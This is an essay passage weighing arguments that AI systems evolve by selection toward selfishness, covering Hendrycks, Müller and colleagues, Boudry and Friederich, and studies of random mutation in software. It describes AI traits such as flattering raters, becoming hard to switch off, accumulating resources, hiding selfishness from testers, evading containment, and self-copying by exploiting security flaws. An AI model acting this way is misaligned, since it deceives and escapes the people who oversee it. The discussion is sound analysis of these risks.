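Developers could stop selection from spreading a trait by repairing the agents that have it. Suppose half of all agents have weak legal constraints, and companies make 1.2 copies of each of these for every copy of a law-abiding agent. Selection alone would raise their share from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. But if developers repair 10% of the new weakly constrained agents each generation, the share falls to 49.1% after one generation and eventually settles at 40%. If they repair more than one in six, the weakly constrained agents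 die out. So we can't predict which way AI agents will change overall just from knowing that they meet the conditions for natural selection. That depends on how hard people push back and whether they can recognise the trait they are trying to remove.

Evolution is also slower when it relies on developers for variation. The very short generations that Hendrycks counts on, with up to thousands of modifications an hour, are possible only once AI systems make the changes. If a company releases a new model every three months, the 145 generations that a 10% advantage needed in the earlier example would take 36 years. Commercial advantages can be much larger than 10%, so a market may change faster than this, but still far more slowly than it could with thousands of modifications an hour.

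### Why the winners might be selfish

Hendrycks illustrates selfishness with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat them both. The fluke then infects the cow. It has no intentions, but flukes that did this left more offspring. He thinks several traits could help AI systems spread in a similar way:

- Being useful makes people adopt a system, but so does merely appearing useful. If human raters reward an AI system for answers they believe are true, it may learn to tell them what they want to hear.
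- Being hard to switch off helps a system survive. If a company has two equally good systems, it can more easily get rid of the one that is less entangled in its daily operations.
- Gaining resources and influence makes a system better at most tasks, so its owners have a reason to keep it and to make more copies.

The second trait does not require a desire to survive. Some banks, for example, still run decades-old software because replacing it would be risky and expensive.

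However, Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts as selfish AI systems that help people develop smarter AI that happens to be harder to interpret. A definition this broad makes it easy to show that selection favours selfish AI, but much of that selfishness is ordinary automation, whereas displacement requires traits that stop people from reversing their decisions.

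Hendrycks thinks this happens through a feedback loop. At first, people choose which systems to copy. The systems that win are persuasive, deeply embedded and lightly supervised, which makes it harder for people to choose differently next time. If AI systems then develop their own successors, people have even less influence over the next generation. By then, Hendrycks expects AI to be far more capable than humans. He says computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI system could do the equivalent of 11 days of thinking every second. A human committee could not supervise such a system closely.

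### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Evolution also produces cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives raising another ant's offspring. If natural selection can make animals kind to one another, it might make AI systems kind to us. Hendrycks replies by asking whether each mechanism that sustains altruism would extend to AI systems' treatment of humans.

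Reciprocity works when both sides have something to offer. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which can't do much for them in return. Hendrycks thinks very capable AI systems would eventually have little to gain from helping humans, though they might still cooperate among themselves. AI systems would still have reason to help humans as long as they depended on people for chips, electricity and repairs, so the argument assumes that this dependence will end.

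Kin selection favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that an altruistic trait can spread if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely related they are. Full siblings have an r of ½, so helping a sibling pays off if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the correct version supports his conclusion. Between humans and AI systems r is practically zero, so no benefit would be large enough. Between two copies of the same model it is close to one. If kin selection affected AI at all, it would make AI systems favour each other.

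Selection between groups has the same drawback. A group that cooperates can defeat one that does not, but this protects only the members who contribute. Once humans no longer contribute, a group of only AI systems would do better than one that included humans. Cooperation within a group also may not extend to outsiders. Chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop but can be vicious to other troops.

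Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to rely on more intelligent AI being more moral, as some people hope it will be. This would require three things to be true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems that know them will act on them. The second could fail, for example, if a utilitarian AI system concluded that replacing humans with happier digital minds would produce more pleasure. Hendrycks thinks each of the three is possible, but if each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were would be only 51%.

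Hendrycks has more hope for incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that restrain selfish agents, though he thinks all of them have flaws. His example of a bad incentive is a Paris dog that was given a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine, then pushed several more children in and rescued them before people realised what it was doing. The case against natural altruism is fairly convincing for AI systems that no longer need us, but it does not show that systems which people still train and pay for will become hostile.

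### Evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, approach the problem from biology. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry developed the theory of "major transitions" in evolution with John Maynard Smith. A major transition is a change in how evolution itself works. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), there have been only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Müller and colleagues think the next could be evolvable AI, which they define as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They say it may soon emerge from current trends.

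They worry less about AI that humans breed than about ecosystem scenarios, where they say selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, where parasites evolved even though none of the programs could think. They also list developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution, such as automated searches for better prompts and models, agents that deploy themselves, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code.

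Like Farmer and Belin, Müller and colleagues do not expect AI evolution to depend on chance mutations. Bacteria can acquire whole working genes from other bacteria, a process called horizontal gene transfer. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, writing about the paper for Stuff, explains that a language model might similarly work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them and add it. Each new feature would arrive complete, which avoids the problem that half a feature is usually useless. The new code might still not work with the old code, and the model would have to be good enough at programming to connect them.

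Such a system might be dangerous well before it was as intelligent as a human. Müller and colleagues, in a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, call artificial general intelligence an arbitrary threshold. They think the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity may matter more. Bacteria and viruses have no intelligence, yet they can evolve ways around human defences and kill millions of people. This does not show that something without intelligence can take control of our future, so it is a better argument for early harm than for early displacement.

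### Imperfect containment and antibiotic resistance

People would presumably try to delete any AI system that was spreading by itself. Müller and colleagues warn that this could make the problem worse, just as widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistant bacteria. They say that containment that is not 100% efficient will select for AI systems that can evade it.

Suppose a million escaped programs each make ten copies and then stop running. Defenders find and delete 99% of the copies, so each generation is a tenth the size of the one before. But one of the original programs has a change that lets half of its copies avoid deletion, so its descendants multiply fivefold every generation. After four generations only about 725 programs remain, and the defenders seem to have won. After nine there are nearly two million, almost all resistant.

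This can only happen if the programs vary, because if they were all exact copies, none would be resistant and the population would die out. The requirement of 100% efficiency is also too strict. Defenders in this example would win if they deleted more than 90% of the copies of every variant, because each program would then leave fewer than one surviving copy on average. Similarly, vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. The difficulty would be maintaining that deletion rate against variants that nobody had seen before, especially if an AI system were designing them.

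### Complete control of reproduction

Breeding AI under human control would be safer, but Müller and colleagues do not think it would be safe enough. Farmers have mostly selected animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks, which don't make them harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and we can control other species because ours is greater.

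Different people also select for different things. A company may train a model to be docile, but a social media platform may then prefer the version that holds users' attention, and a criminal may prefer the version that is best at hacking. Müller and colleagues say that with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but with many breeders.

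Müller and colleagues want to restrict replication, treat model variants as genetic material and change selection pressures so that they do not favour deception. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, summarises their main recommendation as central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". That would be extremely hard to achieve, because many people already have copies of open-weight models and files are easy to copy. Regulators would also need to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but say it needs measurable thresholds. They propose assessing an AI deployment's capacity to evolve, as well as how capable or deceptive the model is.

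### Where the two papers differ

In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* cited Hendrycks as an expert whose judgement converges with theirs. Hendrycks does agree with them that regulation is urgent, but they disagree about which kind of selection is dangerous and whether it has started.

Hendrycks thinks market competition drives the selection, and he says it has already been eroding safety. In his view, it matters little that humans choose the products, because competition limits their choices. His wording is sometimes more cautious than his title, since he says only that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development. Müller and colleagues think the worst danger comes when humans no longer control selection. Boudry reads them as claiming that current techniques are bringing AI dangerously close to this point, not that it has already reached it. Their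 remarks about open-weight models blur the line between selection that humans control and selection that they don't, because they describe human choices as a kind of ecology.

Because of this disagreement, different evidence would weaken each argument. If customers and regulators consistently rewarded AI systems that are obedient and easy to correct, that would seriously weaken Hendrycks's argument, even if those systems were evolving quickly. It would not undermine the argument of Müller and colleagues, which would be much weaker if AI systems proved unable to reproduce with inherited variation outside human control.

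It also affects what governments should do. An effective ban on self-replicating AI would prevent most of what Müller and colleagues fear, but it would do little about the process Hendrycks describes, in which companies do the copying and each has a commercial reason to continue.

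## The view that AI is bred under human control

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, they argue that what matters most is who decides which variants get copied. If people keep choosing obedient systems, AI will become more obedient, wherever the variants came from. Their argument therefore does not depend on the objection that code is too fragile to evolve through random mutation.

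Boudry and Friederich disagree about AI risk in general. According to Boudry's blog summary of *The Selfish Machine*, Friederich was much more worried than Boudry, and they had spent years trying to persuade each other. Friederich became less worried about evolution but remained worried about other scenarios, while Boudry now takes evolution more seriously. Their paper also sets aside instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running and gather resources. AI could be dangerous for that reason even if they are right about evolution.

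### Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions divide populations into those that evolve by natural selection and those that do not. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed a set of scales instead, so that a population can be more or less Darwinian. Each scale is one dimension of a "Darwinian space". Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of the book, discuss five main dimensions:

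- Fidelity of heredity (H) is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is very low, copying errors destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them.
- Abundance of variation (V) is how much individuals differ. Without any variation, selection has nothing to act on.
- Competitive interaction (α) is how far one individual's reproduction comes at the expense of another's.
- Continuity of the fitness landscape (C) is high if small changes to an individual usually make small changes to its fitness. If it is very low, the population gets stuck because no path of small improvements leads anywhere better.
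- Dependence on intrinsic character (S) is how far success comes from an individual's own features and not from accidents such as lightning strikes. If it is very low, the population changes mostly by chance.

Populations that score high on all of these are the typical cases of Darwinian evolution and can produce complex new structures. Godfrey-Smith adds three dimensions for reproduction: whether each new individual starts from a bottleneck such as a single cell (B), whether only specialised parts such as eggs and sperm reproduce (G), and how much the parts of an individual depend on one another (I). Humans score high on all three, and buffalo herds score low.

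In this framework, the random-mutation objection is the claim that C is very low for computer code. But O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, shows why a single score for C can mislead. A population whose whole fitness landscape is moderately smooth could have the same average score as one whose landscape is half flat and half rugged, even though the two would evolve very differently. Hintze's self-replicating models seem to have the second kind of landscape, since changes to comments did no harm while changes to the working code were usually fatal. Godfrey-Smith's answer to such problems is to use rough scores, perhaps only "high" and "low", and to treat the space as an aid to thinking.

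### Where AI development fits

It is hard to say even roughly how faithfully AI models are copied from one generation to the next. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and so do cells, which generally make no more than one error per ten billion DNA letters copied. But a company usually trains a new model, reusing some of the old data, code and ideas, rather than copying the last one with a few errors, so fidelity depends on what one counts as a copy. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not say whether variation among AI systems would come from copying errors or from designers, or whether the changes would be small or large.

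Competition (α) is clearly high, because companies fight over customers and computing power. Dependence on intrinsic character (S) is probably lower than it looks. A mediocre model can spread because its owner already has a billion customers, and in that case we can learn little from its success about which traits selection will favour.

Boudry and Friederich also consider where inherited traits come from. In typical Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit from a few parents, and the lines of descent form a branching tree. AI companies borrow ideas from competitors and from open models, so the lines of descent cross. Engineers also replace whole designs at once, while a typical population changes in small steps. They think natural selection "loses traction" under these conditions.

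That may be true as a matter of classification, but a less typical Darwinian process can still be faster or more dangerous. Horizontal gene transfer mixes bacterial lineages in the same way, and as Open Forum explains, it helps bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

Most of the argument rests on directedness, or how far intelligent agents guide the process. This dimension is not on Godfrey-Smith's list, which he called "obviously incomplete". Boudry and Friederich borrow it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used Darwinian spaces to describe human culture. Engineers can direct variation by predicting which changes will work, and selection by deciding what to keep. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection matters more. Dog breeders, for example, got the dogs they wanted without designing mutations.

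Populations can also become less Darwinian. The cells in an animal's body descend from free-living cells that competed with one another, but a liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation of animals, however well it does. Godfrey-Smith calls this change "de-Darwinizing". Dennett thinks the same has happened to much of human culture, as people increasingly plan things like legal systems that once developed without much thought. Deployed chatbots are a little like liver cells, since the copies that answer users' questions do not normally produce the next model. But the comparison also shows how control can fail, because cancer cells start competing again and kill millions of people a year despite the body's many defences.

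### Dogs and language models

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with animal breeding to prepare readers for the idea that nature could also select. Boudry and Friederich use the same comparison to show how different the results of breeding and natural selection can be. The usual test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. Dogs mostly pass, but house cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them roam unsupervised and choose their own mates.

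Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. People often kill a dog that attacks a human, or at least don't breed it, so aggression towards people lowers a dog's fitness. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions but produces almost the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad one, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems evolve, and then draws conclusions about selfishness that follow only if nobody is guiding the selection.

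By the same test, today's AI is domesticated. Developers decided what to train and release, and they try to remove behaviour that customers and regulators dislike. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich think the breeder's preferences already explain a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, so it adds nothing to say that the spaniel's genes use the ears to manipulate breeders. They think it likewise adds nothing to say that obedient AI systems are manipulating humans into copying them.

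They caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill people, yet both would count as domesticated. The comparison therefore implies only that AI will have the traits its breeders select for. Those traits are good for the rest of us only if the breeders want the right things and can recognise them.

Domestication is also incomplete in animals. Dogs still bite, and after thousands of years of breeding, cattle still struggle when people try to kill them. AI has no wild ancestors, so on Boudry's account it has no old survival instinct to breed out. This difference favours AI, provided that training does not create a similar instinct.

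### Obedience under market competition

Hendrycks's main reply would be that competition compels the breeders to make choices they would otherwise avoid. *The Selfish Machine* responds by comparing AI with two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power also feared that competition would erode safety, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not make a technology more dangerous if customers, regulators and courts reward safety.

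Both examples depend heavily on that condition. A plane crash is public, investigators usually find the cause, and the victims include the airline's own customers. An AI agent that quietly breaks the law may benefit its owner and harm other people. Nuclear power is even weaker evidence about markets, because Boudry attributes much of its safety to public fear and regulation that he considers excessive. The examples refute the claim that competition always makes technology less safe, but we cannot infer from them what customers and regulators will demand of AI.

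Boudry and Friederich discuss two differences between AI and technologies such as reactors and aircraft. AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to list everything that could go wrong. The two authors reply that this also means many different people will test AI systems against many different requirements, which should not favour selfishness in particular. Engineers also understand neural networks much less well than aircraft. But for most of history breeders knew nothing about genes, and their selection was not blind even though it sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

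On competition between countries, *The Selfish Machine* points out that even a hostile government wants weapons that obey it and would gain nothing from an AI system that turned on its makers. This seems right about what governments want, but it does not show that they would wait until they were sure a system would obey them.

### Selection for usefulness and flattery

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) extends the argument from selfishness to values in general. Heylighen starts from the fact that a living thing must constantly rebuild itself or die. Natural selection has therefore given organisms a drive to survive, along with tastes, fears and pains that steer them away from danger. A language model does not maintain itself. If its data centre lost power, it would stop, and Heylighen says it would do nothing to prevent this.

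Users' demands act as the selection pressure on AI, both in the market and during training, when feedback strengthens responses that people like and weakens the rest. Heylighen concludes that AI tends to become submissive and sycophantic, "slavishly pleasing its users". He thinks the danger is that it will worsen people's delusions or unhealthy emotions by agreeing with them. He says this has already led some users to psychosis or suicide.

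This fits the breeding comparison well but makes it less comforting. Users reward flattery even when it harms them, so breeders can get what they select for and still regret it. Flattery could also weaken human control, because a system that tells its overseers what they want to hear is harder to supervise, even if it has no desire for power.

Heylighen also expects language models to absorb ordinary morality from human writing, since most authors condemn murder and theft. Boudry argues that models sometimes appear to scheme because the same writing also describes deceit, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do. Both effects are plausible, but together they suggest that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its situation.

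### If AI goes feral

Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they reproduced without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They cite Robotic Park, a walled jungle imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army breeds the ultimate soldier by letting millions of robots fight for control of a robot factory. They cannot rule out somebody doing this deliberately, or an AI system escaping by accident. By 2026, Boudry thought it plausible that some AI would eventually go feral.

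One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. An AI system that escaped human control might likewise stay docile for a while. How long it did so would depend on whether docility helped or hindered its reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI systems intelligent enough to plan their own evolution. They see no reason for such systems to submit to blind selection when they could design their successors. But if several of these systems designed successors and competed for the same computers, those whose plans produced more copies would still become more common, just as the market selects among companies even though companies plan. Humans could also lose control to a single AI system that improved itself, without any natural selection. Boudry and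 Friederich agree that such scenarios deserve serious attention, but do not count them as Darwinian.

### Many breeders or an ecosystem

In their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues called the domestication argument falsely reassuring. Boudry answered on his blog, in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then in *Domesticated, not feral*, a July letter to the journal that had published the paper. In the letter, he accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but calls Müller and colleagues' view of how close it is "overstated". They published a short reply, and he responded again on his blog.

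They disagree first about whether the many people who modify open-weight models are breeders or part of an ecosystem. Boudry points out that breeding was never centralised. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties, often without meaning to. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, as they did with dogs, which makes it less likely that AI will converge on one selfish type.

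Boudry is right that having many human selectors is different from having none. But harm doesn't require convergence if a single dangerous lineage is enough. Suppose a thousand groups modify a model independently, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a version that escapes and spreads. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding more groups would increase both the variety of models and this risk.

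Some of those breeders will be platforms that want attention-grabbing models, or criminals who want models that are good at hacking. Boudry compares them to tobacco companies that make cigarettes more addictive, because the harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution. This distinction helps in deciding whom to regulate, but it matters less to the people harmed. A criminal who breeds AI to evade defences may also be selecting for much the same traits as blind evolution would.

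### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues object mainly that breeding AI for intelligence, unlike breeding cows for milk, erodes the breeder's control. Boudry gives chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance must come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

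The example shows that ability and motive are separate, but a chess program can only choose chess moves. Developers now select general models for abilities that a system could use to get around its owners, such as writing code and carrying out long plans. The motive might not be hard to supply. Boudry himself says someone could program it directly, and an AI agent might need only an instruction to keep itself running at all costs.

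### Whether tests can catch rare failures

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues say that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can test complex AI systems only by their behaviour. Selecting on behaviour, which biologists would call selecting on the phenotype, can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry grants that this carries some risk, but says that all breeders worked this way until recently. For thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and temperament, without knowing anything about genetics.

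This answers the claim that such selection is not really breeding, but not the point about rare failures. Suppose a developer runs a million independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about three in a million. The developer can be fairly confident only that the rate is below three in a million, which would still allow about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Dog breeders could accept such a rate because one dangerous dog can injure only a limited number of people. Whether AI developers can accept it depends on how much damage one failure does. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same in tests and in use.

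An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness in order to survive. *The Selfish Machine* considers this possibility and objects that the argument is circular, since the AI must already be selfish to have something to hide. That is a fair objection to the claim that evolution creates selfishness. But the selfishness could come from another source, such as instrumental convergence, and selection could then preserve it because nobody noticed it.

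### Deception by today's models

Müller and colleagues cite deception by current models as evidence that developers cannot tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks the models only appear to deceive. In his view, real deception must serve the deceiver's interests, though it need not be conscious. A moth does not know that its wing patterns are misleading, but they help its genes spread. According to Boudry, a deployed language model gains nothing comparable, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. Companies also retrain models they catch deceiving people, so deception should lower a model's fitness.

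Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that the systems could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception can be "worrying enough".

Deception by today's AI systems is therefore poor evidence that AI is already evolving by itself. Boudry is right that such evolution would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations. But he concludes too quickly that selection works against deception, since retraining penalises only the deception that people notice. In Hendrycks's example, raters reward false answers that they believe. This is the kind of feedback loop Boudry says is missing, although it operates during training rather than after release.

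### How near the danger is

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while humans have always controlled AI. He also disputed one of their main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, because humans chose the programming tests that largely determine which of its agents have offspring.

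Müller and colleagues said that he had misread the comparison. They meant that people knew before 2020 how new animal diseases could reach humans, and could have regulated the risks more strictly. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledged that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but said that the behaviour could make uncontrolled evolution possible. These experiments are better evidence than the comparison with Wuhan because they concern an ability that feral AI would need, although copying alone does not provide inherited variation.

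They also invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. Boudry replied that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power would have prevented, and for blindness that Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to provide vitamin A, could have prevented. But he is open to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents. If any get loose, he expects a long arms race between them and defenders aided by obedient AI systems.

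Both sides would find it easier to judge how close AI is to going feral if they agreed on what to measure. Rana and Singh suggest checking an AI deployment for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Rewards, markets or attempts to evade controls favour some versions over others.
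- It has access to outside resources such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They would require developers to keep records of each system's lineage and would bar AI systems from renting cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. By this standard, an open-weight model that hobbyists modify and share already has inheritance, variation and selection, but people still do the copying. An agent that could rent a server, install a modified copy of itself and pay the bill would have all five properties.

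## What random changes do to working programs

Stevens tried two mutations, and Schützenberger relied on what programmers in 1966 knew from experience. Schulte, Fry and colleagues later made thousands of random changes to 22 working programs for *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), and 36.8% of the changed versions still passed all their tests.

The programs had about 159,000 lines of C in total. Most were software that people actually use, such as the search tool grep and the database redis. The others were four short sorting programs and four programs from a collection built for research on software testing. Schulte and colleagues used three kinds of mutation:

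- delete a statement;
- copy a statement to another place in the program;
- swap two statements.

They did the same with assembly code, the readable form of the machine instructions that a compiler produces. They counted a mutant as neutral if it compiled and passed every test. To avoid easy successes, they changed only code that the tests ran, and they counted mutants that compiled to identical instructions as one.

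On average, 33.9% of the changes to source code and 39.6% of the changes to assembly code were neutral. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) repeated the experiment in Java and also concluded that mutational robustness is an inherent property of software.

Schulte and colleagues cite estimates that about 16% of mutations in fruit flies and 30% in hominids are effectively neutral. The comparison with software is loose, because swapping two statements is not much like changing a letter of DNA, but it doesn't support the idea that software is much more fragile than living things.

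### Whether weak tests inflate the figure

A mutant can pass its tests and still be broken, so poor tests can make programs look more robust than they are. When Schulte and colleagues tested only whether mutants of a sorting program compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% passed. With proper tests, only about 27% did. More than half of the mutants therefore ran without crashing but did not sort correctly, a very different kind of failure from Stevens's syntax errors.

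They then compared programs with good and bad tests. The sorting programs had tests that covered every instruction, and 26.7% of their mutants were neutral. The research collection had thousands of tests per program, and the figure was 29.8%. For the everyday programs, whose tests ran only 38% of the code on average, it was 43.7%.

Schulte and colleagues conclude that poor tests do not fully explain the robustness they found. That seems right, since even the best-tested programs survived about a quarter of the changes. But weak tests probably inflate the overall average of 36.8%, so 25% to 30% is a safer estimate. At the assembly level, for example, the audio encoder oggenc still passed after 22.1% of changes with one set of tests and 72.3% with another.

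The researchers also examined 35 neutral mutants of one sorting program by hand. All 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables in ways that did not matter, and six did unnecessary work. Most of these harmless changes are not very interesting.

### Characters, statements and machine instructions

The result also depends on what a mutation changes. *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, a dissertation that builds on the same experiments, compares five ways of mutating the four sorting programs. *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution* gives these averages, each based on 4,000 mutants:

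| What the mutations rearranged | Neutral mutants |
|---|---|
| C source code, using the CLang tool | 3.1% |
| C source code, using the Cil tool | 21.0% |
| The compiler's intermediate code (LLVM) | 35.1% |
| Assembly code | 35.2% |
| The finished executable file | 15.8% |

The two figures for C source code differ sevenfold, probably because the CLang tool was immature and made clumsy edits. Executable files are fragile because their instructions refer to one another by position, so a change that moves some of the code can leave the rest pointing to the wrong places. Assembly code uses names instead, and the computer works out the positions afterwards.

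*Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin* (Petke, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in ten Java projects, the largest with about 500,000 lines. Edits to whole statements passed the tests about three times as often as edits to whole lines. A line may contain only part of a statement, so moving it can easily break the program's syntax.

Stevens's BASIC test changed single characters, which is harsher still because nearly every misspelt keyword causes an error. Deleting whole lines from the same program is often less drastic. Without line 130, it prints every prime up to 101 except 2. Without line 160, it prints 2 and all the odd numbers from 3 to 101. Both mutants run to the end and get many of the answers right. At the other extreme, some languages, like those used for digital organisms, are designed so that almost any sequence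 of instructions runs.

No single figure, therefore, describes how fragile software is. Schulte and colleagues admit that a competent programmer could probably design mutations to produce any level of robustness. Their mutations also have an advantage, because they only rearrange code that somebody has already written. Stevens's test fairly illustrates what typing errors do to BASIC, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of random change.

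### Ten changes in a row

The earlier example of selection gave a program a one-in-ten chance of surviving each change. At 30%, which is closer to what Schulte and colleagues measured, its chance of surviving ten in a row without selection is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or about six in a million.

Finding one working program this way would take about 170,000 attempts. With cumulative selection, which keeps only the survivors of each step, it takes about 33 attempts.

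The dissertation tested this with a sorting program in assembly code. One search used selection, mutating only working variants, while the other accumulated random changes without checking whether the program still worked. Each produced 262,144 mutants across the same range of distances from the original. The search with selection found 28,055 working variants, compared with 1,342 for the other. Without selection, the share of working mutants fell almost exactly as the multiplication predicts, and no mutant with more than eight changes worked.

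The calculation assumes that programs do not become more fragile as harmless changes accumulate. Schulte and colleagues tested this by accumulating 250 neutral changes in another sorting program, more than the number of instructions it contained. The variants became slightly more robust, even when they were not allowed to grow. Biologists call a set of working variants connected by single neutral changes a neutral network (unrelated to the neural networks used in AI). A population can drift through such a network and reach improvements that were not available from its starting point.

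Larger programs may tolerate several changes better than the simple calculation suggests. In the Java projects, between 12% and 34% of single statement edits passed the tests, and between 2% and 6% of five-edit sequences did. If each edit had an independent 34% chance of passing, only 0.5% of the sequences would have passed. The difference is probably partly because all five edits were in the same method (a named block of code), and some methods tolerate changes much better than others.

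Selection did not help much with changes that are useful only in combination. The dissertation examined 50,723 working variants that were two to four random changes away from the original. Only 399 had passed through a broken version, and about half of those had just undone the damage. The critics are therefore right that evolution struggles when the intermediate steps do not work, but wrong to assume that nearly all intermediate steps are broken.

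### Repairing and speeding up real software

Neutral changes leave a program working, but evolution also needs some changes that improve it. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral mutants of each program, without using any test that could detect the bugs. About one in 270 mutants (207 of 55,000) fixed at least one bug, and together they fixed 12 of the 55 bugs. Only 3% of the repairs changed the faulty line itself. Simple planted bugs are easier to fix than most real problems, so one in 270 is a generous estimate of how often random changes help.

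GenProg, which grew out of the bug-repair method that Regehr criticised, deliberately searches for such changes. William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, says in an article he co-wrote for The Conversation that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in programs ranging from a media player to a Tetris game.

That number needs a large caveat, because a GenProg repair counts as successful if the program passes its tests. When Martin Rinard and colleagues at MIT examined the patches, they found that the great majority were incorrect and simply removed functionality. Petke and colleagues similarly found that in Java, deleting a statement was the change most likely to pass the tests. The median pass rate was 30.2% for deletions, compared with 11.6% for copying a statement and 9.6% for replacing one with another.

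Random mutation has a better record at making correct programs faster or more efficient, because a computer can measure speed directly and compare the output with the original's. Engineers call this genetic improvement. Langdon's article describes a system that made a program of more than 50,000 lines run 70 times faster. The dissertation reports cutting the energy used by a set of standard benchmark programs by 20% compared with the best available compiler settings. Petke and colleagues report that developers have adopted evolved patches for large open-source bioinformatics software, and that several companies have used automated repair in their own development.

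The gains depend on how much room for improvement people have left in the code. *The 15th International Workshop on Genetic Improvement @ICSE 2026*, from Genetic Improvement of Software, lists a recent result by Langdon and Carol Hanna, who applied evolution to 128 lines of parallel code that experts had already optimised by hand. Within hours the code ran 2% faster, which is a real improvement to expert work but far less than 70 times.

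### AutoML-Zero

All of these systems start with working software, but in *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) asked whether evolution could produce a machine-learning algorithm from only basic mathematical operations. Press coverage of this system prompted Mind Matters to object that no search method is universally good.

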